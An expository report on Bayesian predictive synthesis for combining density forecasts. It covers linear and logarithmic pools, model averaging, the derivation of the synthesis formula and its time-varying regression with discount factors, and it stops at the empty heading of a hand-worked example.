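# Bayesian predictive synthesis: combining forecasting models with unrestricted weights and bias correction

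## Forecast distributions and the usual ways of combining them

Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS) is a statistical framework for combining several forecasts of the same quantity into one. A central bank trying to predict next year's inflation may have several econometric models, a survey of outside economists and the judgement of its own staff, and these sources will usually disagree. In the BPS literature, each source is an agent, and the person or institution that must produce the final forecast is the decision maker. The decision maker treats the agents' forecasts as data and learns from their record how to use them. Most applications so far concern macroeconomic and financial time series, and they usually combine the forecasts with a regression whose coefficients change over time. An agent's coefficient may be negative, the coefficients need not sum to one, and an intercept corrects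 for errors that all the agents share. The established methods for combining whole forecast distributions allow none of these things, and these limits are the main argument for BPS.

### Forecasts as distributions

A point forecast is a single number, such as inflation of 2.5 per cent. A density forecast is a probability density over every value the outcome could take, so the area under the curve between 2 and 3 per cent is the probability of inflation in that range. A leading example is the fan chart that the Bank of England has published each quarter since 1996. According to the Bank's guide to the chart, quoted in *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics* (Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018), if today's economic circumstances recurred on 100 occasions, its policy committee would expect growth to fall in the darkest central band on 30 of them and somewhere inside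 the fan on 90.

A density forecast can be wrong in its location or in its width. Bias is an error of location, in which the centre of the distribution is systematically too high or too low. An overconfident agent reports densities that are too narrow, so outcomes fall outside its 90 per cent interval more often than one time in ten. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define calibration as the statistical consistency between forecast distributions and observations. The usual check evaluates each forecast's cumulative distribution function $F$ at the outcome $y$. If the forecasts are calibrated, the values $F(y)$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster towards 0 if the forecasts run too high, and towards both ends if the forecasts are overconfident.

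Calibration alone does not make a forecast good. In an example from Gneiting and colleagues, a state $\mu$ takes a new value each day from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. One forecaster observes $\mu$ and reports that distribution. Another ignores $\mu$ and reports the long-run distribution, normal with mean 0 and variance 2, every day. Both pass the calibration check, but the first forecaster is preferable because its densities are sharper, meaning more concentrated. Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

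### How forecasts are scored

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, both centre their forecasts of inflation on 2 per cent in each of two quarters. Both forecast densities are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for A and 0.5 for B. Inflation turns out to be 3 per cent in the first quarter and 2 per cent in the second.

The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the average squared distance between point forecasts and outcomes. It is $(1^2+0^2)/2 = 0.5$ for both A and B because it does not depend on width.

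The log score adds up the logarithm of the density that a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$LS = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log h_t(y_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the density reported for period $t$ and $y_t$ the outcome. Higher is better. In the first quarter A's density at 3 per cent is 0.242, with logarithm −1.42, and B's is 0.108, with logarithm −2.23. In the second quarter, when both centres are exactly right, A scores −0.92 and B −0.23. The totals are −2.34 for A and −2.45 for B, so B's narrow density gained less from the hit than it lost from the miss. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, use this score because it is proper, which means that forecasters who want the best expected score should report what they really believe. It is also local, depending only on the density at the value that occurred. Apart from rescaling, no other rule has both properties.

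The BPS literature mostly reports differences in log score. McAlinn and West (2017), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, compare a rival method $s$ with BPS through the log predictive density ratio (LPDR):

$$\text{LPDR} = \sum_{t} \log \frac{p_s(y_t)}{p_{\text{BPS}}(y_t)}.$$

A negative value favours BPS. If A's forecasts came from BPS and B's from the rival, the LPDR would be −2.45 + 2.34 = −0.11. The measure is a running total, so its size depends on how many periods it covers.

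### Linear and logarithmic pools

The simplest way to combine densities is to average them. With $J$ agents reporting densities $h_1,\dots,h_J$, the linear pool is

$$p(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j h_j(y), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j} w_j = 1.$$

Weights that meet both conditions are called convex weights. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has in effect published an equally weighted linear pool for inflation and output growth since 1968. Geweke and Amisano note that both conditions are necessary and sufficient for the result to be a density whatever densities the agents report. A negative weight could make the sum negative wherever that agent's density is high and the others are low.

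The same conditions confine the pool's forecast. Its mean is the weighted average of the agents' means $\mu_j$, and with convex weights

$$\min_j \mu_j \;\le\; \sum_j w_j \mu_j \;\le\; \max_j \mu_j ,$$

since replacing every mean by the smallest one can only lower the sum, and replacing every mean by the largest can only raise it. If one model predicts inflation of 3 per cent and another 4 per cent, no convex weights will produce a forecast of 2 per cent, even if both models have been a point or two too high for years. McAlinn and West give exactly this situation, in which all agents overestimate, as their reason for leaving the coefficients unrestricted.

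The linear pool also tends to be wide. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of work, give its variance as

$$\sum_j w_j \sigma_j^2 + \sum_j w_j (\mu_j - \bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of agent $j$'s density and $\bar\mu$ the mean of the pool. The second term comes purely from disagreement. Two agents who report normal densities with means 3 and 5 and variance 1 produce, at equal weights, a pool with mean 4 and variance 2. Diversity among agents helps a point forecast, because errors cancel, but it can leave the pooled density too wide. When the agents are individually well calibrated the pool may therefore be badly calibrated. When they are overconfident, the extra width can be a help.

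The logarithmic pool multiplies densities instead of adding them:

$$p(y) = c \prod_{j=1}^{J} h_j(y)^{w_j},$$

with $c$ a constant that makes the area under the curve equal to one. This is a weighted geometric mean. For the two agents just described it gives a normal density with mean 4 and variance 1, so disagreement adds no width. Multiplication also lets a very confident agent dominate. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives two possible events the probabilities 0.001 and 0.999 and another gives them 0.5 each. The logarithmic pool at equal weights is about 0.03 and 0.97, where a linear pool would be 0.25 and 0.75. *Combining probability distributions* (2015) counts external Bayesianity among the method's attractions: if all the agents receive the same new evidence, updating first and pooling afterwards leads to the same distribution as pooling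 first and updating afterwards. But the logarithmic pool is no cure for shared bias. With normal densities and convex weights its mean is an average of the agents' means in which agent $j$ counts in proportion to $w_j/\sigma_j^2$, and this too lies inside their range.

### Weights chosen from past performance

Neither formula settles what the weights should be. An optimal prediction pool is a linear pool whose weights maximise its own past log score:

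$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{w} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j h_{tj}(y_t),$$

where $h_{tj}$ is agent $j$'s density for period $t$ and the weights are convex. Hall and Mitchell had proposed such weights in 2007, and Geweke and Amisano worked out their properties. With two agents, the optimal pool leaves out the second only if the ratio $h_{t2}(y_t)/h_{t1}(y_t)$ averages one or less over the sample. An agent with a poor record overall can still clear that bar, because a few outcomes to which the first agent gave almost no density make some of the ratios enormous. In their application to daily returns on the S&P 500 index, Geweke and Amisano found that models clearly inferior by their own scores received positive weights, and the pools substantially outperformed their best components.

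Stacking comes from a different tradition but leads to nearly the same place. It began in the 1990s as a way of averaging point predictions, with weights that minimise squared error on data held out from the fitting. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole distributions:

$$w^{\text{stack}} = \arg\max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Big( \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\, h_j^{(-i)}(y_i) \Big),$$

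again with convex weights. Here $h_j^{(-i)}(y_i)$ is the density that model $j$ gives to observation $i$ after a fit to all the other observations. An optimal prediction pool scores each model on the next period, and stacking scores it on each left-out observation in turn. In both, the weights reflect how well the blend predicts, and nothing in the calculation supposes that any of the models is true.

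### Bayesian model averaging and misspecification

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) does make that supposition. It is a linear pool in which the weight of each model $M_k$ is the posterior probability that $M_k$ is the true one:

$$p(y \mid \text{data}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(M_k \mid \text{data})\; p(y \mid M_k, \text{data}), \qquad P(M_k \mid \text{data}) \propto P(M_k)\, p(\text{data} \mid M_k).$$

The last factor is the marginal likelihood, the probability density of all the data under the model once the prior has averaged out its unknown parameters. For a Bayesian model its logarithm is the log score over the sample. The odds between two models are therefore

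$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid \text{data})}{P(M_2 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}\, \exp(LS_1 - LS_2).$$

Under standard conditions the average difference in log score per period converges to a constant, so the total difference grows in proportion to the sample length, the odds grow exponentially, and one model eventually has all the weight. A model that gains only 0.1 per period on its rival is ahead by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to one, after 100 periods.

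If one of the models is true, Bayesian model averaging (BMA) ends up giving it a weight of one, as a sensible method should, and an optimal pool would do the same. Problems arise when the models are misspecified, meaning that their assumptions do not include the process that generated the data. Yao and colleagues describe the three standard cases. In the M-closed case, the true model is on the list, but nobody knows which one it is. In the M-complete case, a true model exists off the list, but analysts use the listed models for convenience. In the M-open case, analysts know that the true model is off the list but cannot write it down. In the last two cases, BMA converges on the single model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected loss in log score from using that model's density instead of the true one. That model can be much worse than a combination of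 models, and its posterior probability near one gives an unjustified impression of certainty.

*Prediction with Misspecified Models* (Geweke and Amisano, 2012) gives an example with two fixed densities, both wrong. The first is accurate most of the time but assigns a probability below 0.001 to a region where about 5 per cent of outcomes fall. The second covers that region but is much too spread out. Over 100 observations, their expected log scores are −269.1 and −307.5. BMA gives the second model a weight of $1.92 \times 10^{-17}$. The optimal pool gives it a weight of 0.092, which raises the expected score to −230.3, close to the true density's −225.3.

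Their application to US data has the same pattern. It covers seven quarterly series and three types of model that central banks use. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model derives the economy's path from the choices of households and firms, a vector autoregression regresses each series on past values of all the series, and a dynamic factor model summarises many series by a few common movements. The table gives mean log scores per quarter.

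| | 1966–2010 | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | −6.19 | −7.36 | −4.76 | −8.92 |
| Vector autoregression | −6.29 | −8.02 | −4.48 | −8.95 |
| Dynamic factor model | −6.11 | −7.12 | −4.81 | −9.06 |
| Pool, optimal weights | −5.80 | −6.82 | −4.39 | −8.65 |
| Pool, equal weights | −5.80 | −6.85 | −4.49 | −8.66 |

From the early 1970s onward, BMA put essentially all its weight on the factor model. That model had the worst score of the three in both later periods, but its losses were too small to erase the lead it had built up before 1985. The optimal weights in the table maximise the score over the same quarters they are scored on, which no forecaster could have done at the time. Equal weights, which are hard to beat throughout this literature, do almost as well without hindsight. *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, a set of slides by Geweke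 with slightly different figures, includes weights that use only past data. These weights have a total log score of −1043.41, against −1036.72 for equal weights and −1084.96 for BMA.

BMA has defenders even when every model is wrong. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) accepts that the M-open case is the realistic one for economics, but quotes the argument that averaging over a rich class of models can approximate something outside that class better than selecting a single model can. That is plausible while the sample is short or many models fit about equally well, because the weights are then spread out, but it does not help once they have collapsed. The weights are also sensitive to choices of prior that barely affect the forecasts. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1 and has a normal prior with a scale of 10. Widening the scale to 100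 leaves the prior just as flat over that range but divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10.

### What BPS adds

All these methods weight the agents' densities but otherwise accept them as reported. In BPS, a decision maker treats the reported densities as data and models each agent's bias, its overconfidence, and how much its errors overlap with those of the other agents. Johnson and West (2018) show in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* that the linear pool and BMA are special cases. They correspond to particular assumptions about the agents, which the decision maker can reject. The idea comes from the theory of expert opinion, where Winkler in 1968 and Morris in the 1970s treated experts' distributions as evidence for a decision maker. Genest and Schervish (1985) and West and Crosse (1992) found a way to do this without a full probability model for everything the experts might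 report. The theory covered only one-off forecasts until McAlinn and West (circulated in 2017, published in 2019) extended BPS to time series by letting the decision maker's view of the agents change with every new observation.

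## The synthesis formula and where it comes from

Morris, whose work in the 1970s treated experts' forecasts as evidence, likened consulting an expert to performing an experiment, as Valsecchi recounts in *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of the field. An experimenter would apply Bayes' theorem to the result, and a decision maker can do the same. Suppose the question is whether an event $E$ will happen. The decision maker's prior probability is $p$ and the agent reports $f$. Then

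$$P(E \mid f) = \frac{\ell(f \mid E)\,p}{\ell(f \mid E)\,p + \ell(f \mid \bar E)\,(1-p)},$$

where $\ell(f \mid E)$ is the density that the decision maker gives to hearing the report $f$ if $E$ is going to happen, and $\ell(f \mid \bar E)$ the density if it is not.

The theorem is exact, but the decision maker has to supply two whole curves for one agent and one event. With several agents, each reporting a density for inflation, the requirement grows to a joint distribution over inflation and several random curves, including every agent's biases and every overlap between agents. Nobody can write that down with much confidence. BPS rests on a formula that needs far less:

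$$p(y \mid \mathcal H) = \int \alpha(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_J) \prod_{j=1}^{J} h_j(x_j)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_J .$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of agent densities $h_1,\dots,h_J$, $x_j$ is the latent state for agent $j$, and $\alpha$ is the synthesis function, a conditional density for the outcome $y$ given the latent states. The theory assumes that agents report honestly. A separate, game-theoretic literature studies advisers who distort their reports to influence a decision, and Valsecchi finds little connection between the two literatures.

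The formula took about thirty years to reach this form. Lopes and Ascolani (2025), in *A Conversation with Mike West*, record that West began working on agent opinion shortly before moving from Warwick to Duke University in 1988. A series of papers followed in the early 1990s, building on a result about the simplest case.

### One agent and one event

Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, asked what a decision maker can conclude without the full likelihoods. Their decision maker has a prior $p$ for the event and an expectation $\mu$ of the agent's report, and commits to nothing else about the report. Masuda and Irie (2024), in *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula*, call this a partially specified prior. The decision maker then looks for an updating rule $p^*(f)$ that meets a consistency condition:

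$$p = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p^*(f)\,] \quad \text{for every distribution of } f \text{ with mean } \mu .$$

The equation alone is a law of probability, since a current belief must equal the belief one expects, on average, to hold after seeing the evidence. Requiring one rule to satisfy it for every distribution with the right mean is a stronger condition.

Only a straight line does so. Suppose the decision maker thinks that just two reports are possible, $a$ below $\mu$ and $b$ above it. For the mean to be $\mu$, their probabilities must be $(b-\mu)/(b-a)$ and $(\mu-a)/(b-a)$. The consistency condition then puts the point $(\mu, p)$ on the line that joins $(a, p^*(a))$ to $(b, p^*(b))$. This holds for every $a$ and $b$ on either side of $\mu$, so all the points lie on one line:

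$$p^*(f) = p + \lambda\,(f-\mu).$$

The decision maker responds to the surprise in the report, $f-\mu$, so a report equal to $\mu$ leaves their probability unchanged. The constant $\lambda$ can take any value that keeps $p^*(f)$ between 0 and 1.

West and Crosse (1992) rewrote the line in terms of its two ends:

$$p^*(f) = P(E \mid f=1)\, f + P(E \mid f=0)\,(1-f), \qquad \lambda = P(E \mid f=1) - P(E \mid f=0).$$

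The decision maker now has to specify how probable the event is if the agent is certain that it will happen, and how probable it is if the agent is certain that it will not. Suppose these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3. After a report of 0.9, the decision maker's probability is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.75$. If the decision maker had expected a report of 0.4 on average, the prior was $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.5$. The first version of the rule then gives the same answer, $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.9-0.4) = 0.75$.

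The constant $\lambda$ can be negative. If the agent is usually wrong, the two answers might be 0.2 and 0.7, so $\lambda = -0.5$ and a report of 0.9 becomes 0.25. The decision maker learns as much from this agent as from the first.

The ordinary linear pool of two opinions, $wf + (1-w)p$, is the special case in which $\mu = p$ and $\lambda = w$ lies between 0 and 1. In other words, the decision maker expects the agent to agree with the prior on average. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, works backwards from this pool to the likelihoods that a Bayesian must hold in order to arrive at it. With $p$ and $w$ both at 0.5, their ratio is

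$$\frac{\ell(f \mid E)}{\ell(f \mid \bar E)} = \frac{0.5+f}{1.5-f}.$$

Even an agent who declares the event certain can only triple the odds. This pool, with this weight, is unsuitable for a decision maker who thinks a confident agent should be able to raise the odds further.

### From one event to a density

An agent who forecasts a quantity $X$ reports many probabilities at once. Divide the possible values of $X$ into $n+1$ intervals and let $f_i$ be the agent's probability for interval $i$. West and Crosse showed that a decision maker who fixes only the mean of each $f_i$ must use the rule

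$$p^*(f_1,\dots,f_{n+1}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \Pi_i f_i, \qquad \Pi_i = P(E \mid f_i = 1).$$

Each $\Pi_i$ is the decision maker's probability for $E$ if the agent were certain that $X$ falls in interval $i$. Suppose $E$ is inflation above 3 per cent, and the intervals for the agent's forecast are below 2, from 2 to 3, and above 3. A decision maker who doubts the agent might set the $\Pi_i$ at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6. If the agent reports probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the decision maker's probability for $E$ is $0.005 + 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.425$, below the agent's 0.6.

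The continuous formula follows in two steps. First let $E$ be the event that the outcome $Y$ is at most $y$, and write $f_i = H(q_i) - H(q_{i-1})$, where $H$ is the agent's cumulative distribution function and the $q_i$ are the ends of the intervals. As the intervals shrink, the sum becomes an integral:

$$P(Y \le y \mid \mathcal H) = \int \Pi(y \mid x)\, h(x)\, dx .$$

Then differentiate both sides with respect to $y$. The left side becomes the decision maker's density, and the derivative of $\Pi(y \mid x)$ is the synthesis function:

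$$p(y \mid \mathcal H) = \int \alpha(y \mid x)\, h(x)\, dx .$$

The argument also holds when $X$ and $Y$ are different quantities. Johnson and West give the example of a decision maker who wants to forecast tomorrow's closing price of a share but has only a density forecast of the quarterly earnings the company will report before the close. The synthesis function then describes how the decision maker expects the price to respond to earnings.

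### Several agents and a missing proof

With two agents, the corresponding rule weights each pair of extreme reports by the product of the agents' probabilities:

$$p^* = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \Pi_{ik}\, f_{1i}\, f_{2k},$$

where $\Pi_{ik}$ is the decision maker's probability for $E$ if agent 1 were certain of interval $i$ and agent 2 of interval $k$. The same limit turns this sum into the formula at the head of the section. McAlinn and West attributed the many-agent formula to West (1992). When Masuda and Irie went back to the early papers, they found proofs for one agent with many events and for many agents with a single event, but none for many agents with many events. Economists had by then been using the formula for several years. Masuda and Irie supplied two proofs.

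One of them brings in the agents one at a time, and its main idea is already visible with two agents and one event. If the decision maker fixes only the two mean reports $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the consistency condition gives

$$p^*(f_1,f_2) = p + \lambda_1(f_1-\mu_1) + \lambda_2(f_2-\mu_2).$$

For any given $f_2$ this is a straight line in $f_1$, and a straight line is the weighted average of its ends:

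$$p^*(f_1,f_2) = f_1\, p^*(1,f_2) + (1-f_1)\, p^*(0,f_2).$$

Both $p^*(1,f_2)$ and $p^*(0,f_2)$ are straight lines in $f_2$, so the same step applies again:

$$p^*(f_1,f_2) = \Pi_{11} f_1 f_2 + \Pi_{10} f_1(1-f_2) + \Pi_{01}(1-f_1) f_2 + \Pi_{00}(1-f_1)(1-f_2).$$

Here $\Pi_{10}$ is the probability of the event if agent 1 is certain that it will happen and agent 2 is certain that it will not. The expansion contains products of the agents' reports, even though we did not assume that the agents are independent. More agents and finer intervals only add terms to the expansion.

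### The meaning of the synthesis function and the latent states

In the derivation, $\alpha(y \mid x)$ is the forecast the decision maker would make if every agent named an exact value, with agent 1 declaring that the outcome will certainly be $x_1$, agent 2 that it will be $x_2$, and so on. The literature calls these exact values latent because no one observes them; real agents report densities spread over a range of values. The formula averages the decision maker's forecast over the values that the agents consider possible.

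The formula also gives a way to simulate $y$, by repeatedly drawing one value $x_j$ from each agent's density and then drawing $y$ from $\alpha(y \mid x)$. Suppose there is a single agent, which the decision maker believes forecasts one point too high. Given an exact forecast $x$, the decision maker would use a normal density for $y$ with mean $x-1$ and variance 0.5. If the agent reports a normal density with mean 3 and variance 1, the draws of $y$ have mean 2 and variance 1.5, which is the sum of the agent's variance and the 0.5 that reflects the decision maker's doubts about the agent.

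BPS can account for dependence between agents even though the recipe draws the $x_j$ independently. By the time the decision maker draws from the densities, they are known functions, and the product $\prod_j h_j(x_j)$ is a weight computed from them. Dependence enters through what the decision maker expects the reports to look like before they arrive, and through how much agreement between them should count. Suppose the decision maker expects two agents to use nearly the same data, so that they will either both name 2 per cent or both name 4, with equal chances. Each possible pair of reports is a simple product of densities, but the expected product before the reports arrive has half its mass at $(2,2)$ and half at $(4,4)$, which is perfect correlation.

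That expected product,

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{j} h_j(x_j)\Big],$$

is the decision maker's prior for the latent states, and the synthesis function has to agree with it. Averaging $\alpha(y \mid x)$ over $m(x)$ must return the decision maker's prior for the outcome, $p(y)$. When the reports arrive, the decision maker replaces $m(x)$ by $\prod_j h_j(x_j)$ and leaves $\alpha$ alone. If the agents report exactly what the decision maker expected, the forecast stays where it was.

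Johnson and West identify this replacement as Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The rule applies when evidence changes the probabilities of several possibilities without making any of them certain. To apply it, a person keeps the conditional beliefs fixed and averages them again with the new probabilities. In the one-event example, which followed this rule, the conditional beliefs stayed at 0.8 and 0.3 while the weight on the first rose from 0.4 to 0.9.

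### How much the decision maker has to specify

The two-agent proof began with a decision maker who fixes the mean of each agent's reports and nothing about how the reports move together. This modest starting point restricts the synthesis function severely. Putting the four extreme cases into the rule gives $\Pi_{11} - \Pi_{01} = \lambda_1 = \Pi_{10} - \Pi_{00}$, and therefore

$$\Pi_{11} = \Pi_{10} + \Pi_{01} - \Pi_{00}.$$

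Agent 1's certainty adds the same amount to the probability of the event whatever agent 2 reports. A decision maker therefore cannot, for instance, treat either agent's report alone as weak evidence but agreement between them as strong evidence. An interaction term $f_1 f_2$ would allow this, but its average depends on the correlation between the reports. The rule's average would then differ between two priors with the same means but different correlations, so it could not equal $p$ under both.

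Masuda and Irie's other proof also shows, using a prior under which the reports are independent, that an agent's coefficient stays the same whichever other agents the decision maker consults. This is hard to accept when agents overlap. If agent 2 merely repeats agent 1, the second report should change nothing, yet the rule adds $\lambda_2(f_2-\mu_2)$ to an unchanged response to agent 1. The formula still holds, because the proof that adds agents one at a time does not need this step.

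A normal regression with two active agents cannot meet the additivity requirement. Suppose that, if the agents gave the values $x_1$ and $x_2$, a decision maker would forecast inflation with a normal density with mean $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Consider the event that inflation is above 2 per cent.

| Values named by the two agents | Centre of the forecast | Probability of inflation above 2 |
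|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 2 and 0, or 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.159 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 0.500 |

Additivity would require the last probability to be $0.159 + 0.159 - 0.023 = 0.295$. The centre of the forecast is additive in the two named values, but the probabilities are not. A linear pool satisfies additivity because its synthesis function is a sum of terms, one for each agent. Fixing only the marginal means therefore leads to the synthesis formula but excludes the regression that most applications use in it.

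McAlinn and West start from a fuller specification. Their decision maker fixes the whole expected product $m(x)$. With two agents and one event, this means fixing the average of $f_1 f_2$ as well as the averages of $f_1$ and $f_2$. All the priors that remain then agree about the average of $f_1 f_2$, so the interaction term can enter the rule:

$$p^*(f_1,f_2) = c + \lambda_1 f_1 + \lambda_2 f_2 + \kappa f_1 f_2 .$$

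The four values $\Pi_{11}$, $\Pi_{10}$, $\Pi_{01}$ and $\Pi_{00}$ must lie between 0 and 1, and their average, weighted by the expected products, must equal the prior. They no longer have to be additive. The probabilities in the table can meet these conditions, and a normal regression is also allowed. McAlinn and West obtain such a regression by assuming that the outcome and the latent states are jointly normal under the decision maker's prior.

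Using expected products requires the decision maker to specify many more expectations. If two agents each give probabilities for ten intervals, fixing only the means takes 18 numbers, while fixing the expected products takes 99. In practice, decision makers do not choose these numbers one by one. McAlinn and West write down the regression, put a prior on its coefficients, and observe that this is all the combination requires. The expected product guarantees that the regression could come from some coherent prior.

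Even the fuller specification does not cover everything a decision maker might know. McAlinn and West correctly state only that a restricted class of Bayesian models leads to the formula, whereas Masuda and Irie introduce it as the form that a coherent rule must take. Suppose the prior probability of an event is 0.5 and two forecasters both report 0.8. The decision maker would adopt either report alone, and regards the two as independent given whether the event occurs. Each report multiplies the odds by four, so the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability 0.94. The additive rule cannot go above 0.8 here, because larger coefficients would push the probability past one if both forecasters were certain. Genest and Schervish derive a product formula for conditionally independent experts, which a decision maker who is sure of that independence should use.

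0.94 is higher than either report. A weighted sum of the prior and the two reports, with weights that sum to one, can equal 0.94 only if the prior has a negative weight, about −0.47. Romeijn cites a similar general result by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995). If everyone starts from a common prior, only the experts gather evidence, and the decision maker would defer to any one of them, then a linear pool cannot give the decision maker's own prior a positive weight.

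### Choosing the synthesis function

The formula leaves $\alpha$ open, and most of what matters for a forecast depends on it. A decision maker who wants to ignore the agents can set $\alpha$ equal to the prior. One who trusts agent 1 completely can put all its mass at $x_1$. The linear pool and BMA, already mentioned as special cases, lie between these extremes, as do regressions. McAlinn (2017), in *Dynamic modeling and Bayesian predictive synthesis*, presents this breadth as a merit. A sceptic can reply that a framework allowing nearly every pool gives no reason to prefer one of them. Romeijn makes a similar observation about linear pooling. Philosophers have shown that a very wide range of ways to change one's mind can count as Bayesian, so the fact that linear pooling does is neither very surprising nor a strong reason to use it.

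The formula is broad, but it cannot reproduce the logarithmic pool, because a fixed synthesis function $\alpha$ makes the decision maker's forecast linear in each agent's reported probabilities. In the earlier example, one expert gives an event a probability of 0.001, another gives it 0.5, and the equally weighted logarithmic pool gives 0.03. If the first expert had reported 0 or 1 and the second had still reported 0.5, the pool would also have given 0 or 1. A linear forecast that matched the pool at those two points would give 0.001 in the example, instead of 0.03. To reproduce the logarithmic pool, the decision maker would have to change $\alpha$ according to what the agents report, which the derivation does not allow.

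Johnson and West accept that the theory does not single out a best synthesis function. In their own family of models, they write, there is no "correct" form for the function that sets the weights, and the decision maker chooses it. They defend the framework on the grounds that it makes the assumptions and limits of each pooling rule explicit. For example, the linear pool's synthesis function puts probability $w_j$ on the exact value $x_j$. If three models gave inflation rates of 2.1, 2.6 and 3.4 per cent, a user of the pool would have to be certain that one of the three was exactly right and that 2.5 per cent was impossible, which hardly anyone who averages densities believes.

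The regression also has an implication that can be questioned. For a given noise variance, its user would be equally sure of the outcome whether two agents gave inflation values of 2.0 and 2.1 per cent or −3 and 7 per cent, and many people would want to be less sure in the second case. This is less damaging than the other function's implication, because the regression leaves every value of inflation possible. But both functions fit the synthesis formula, so coherence does not favour either one, and the case for the regression has to rest on how plausible its assumptions are and how well it forecasts.

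## The time-varying regression that combines the forecasts

In the regression that McAlinn and West use as their synthesis function, the outcome in period $t$ is

$$y_t = \theta_{t0} + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \theta_{tj}\, x_{tj} + \nu_t, \qquad \nu_t \sim N(0, v_t).$$

Each $x_{tj}$ is agent $j$'s latent state, with the density $h_{tj}$ that the agent reported for that period. The coefficient $\theta_{tj}$ sets how strongly the forecast responds to agent $j$. The intercept $\theta_{t0}$ shifts the forecast up or down whatever the agents report, and $\nu_t$ is the part of the outcome that their states leave unexplained. The intercept and the coefficients together form a vector $\theta_t$, which follows a random walk:

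$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \omega_t, \qquad \omega_t \sim N(0, v_t W_t).$$

The coefficients follow a random walk, so the best guess for each one next quarter is its value this quarter. The matrix $W_t$ determines how far they are likely to move.

If the latent states were observable, this would be an ordinary dynamic linear model, a standard tool of Bayesian forecasting. In BPS the predictors are themselves uncertain, so the width of an agent's density affects the combined forecast. A regression on point forecasts would treat a forecast of 2 per cent the same whether the agent's density was narrow or wide.

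McAlinn and West start the coefficients at equal weights, $1/J$ each, and the intercept at zero, with enough prior variance for the early data to move them. Restricting the coefficients to convex weights would complicate the computation, because it depends on normal distributions, which extend over all real numbers.

### How fast old data lose their influence

With four agents, $W_t$ is a five-by-five matrix, and the decision maker would need one for every period. Discounting replaces all of them with a single number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Let $C_{t-1}$ be the variance matrix of the coefficients after the outcome of period $t-1$, leaving aside a scale factor for the residual variance. The choice

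$$W_t = \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\, C_{t-1}$$

makes the variance matrix just before the next outcome equal to $C_{t-1}/\beta$. As *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018) puts it, each step raises the uncertainty by $100(1-\beta)/\beta$ per cent.

The effect on old data is easiest to see from the inverse of the variance matrix, which measures information. With a constant residual variance $v$, and with $F_t = (1, x_{t1},\dots,x_{tJ})'$ holding the predictors, the update is

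$$C_t^{-1} = \beta\, C_{t-1}^{-1} + F_t F_t'/v .$$

Each period, the regression keeps a share $\beta$ of the old information and adds the new observation, so an observation from $k$ periods ago counts for $\beta^k$. In a long series, these weights add up to about $1/(1-\beta)$.

| Discount factor $\beta$ | Rise in uncertainty per quarter | Weight of a five-year-old observation | Total weight, in quarters |
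|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.82 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 0.36 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 11.1% | 0.12 | 10 |

A separate discount factor $\delta$ serves the same purpose for the residual variance. The model sets $v_t = v_{t-1}\,\delta/\gamma_t$, where $\gamma_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 with mean $\delta$. On average $1/v_t$ equals $1/v_{t-1}$, but the decision maker becomes less sure of its value, so recent errors count for more in the variance estimate.

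McAlinn and West recommend values between 0.9 and 0.99 for both factors. If $\beta$ is too low, the coefficients react to noise, which may slightly improve forecasts at short horizons but worsens them at long ones. If it is too close to one, the coefficients adjust too slowly when a good agent's forecasts get worse. McAlinn and West suggest watching the coefficients during a training period, then raising $\beta$ if the coefficients jump around and lowering it if they barely move. For inflation one quarter ahead, they use $\beta = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.99$. They chose these values partly because they produced good forecasts, which may make the results look somewhat better than they should, although they report that nearby values do not change their main conclusions.

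The appendix to their paper swaps the two symbols, which matters to anyone programming the method. This report follows the main text, where $\beta$ refers to the coefficients. Later papers use other values. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.99 for the coefficients and 0.9 for the residual variance. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2026) sets both at 0.9 so that the weights adapt quickly.

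### One step by hand

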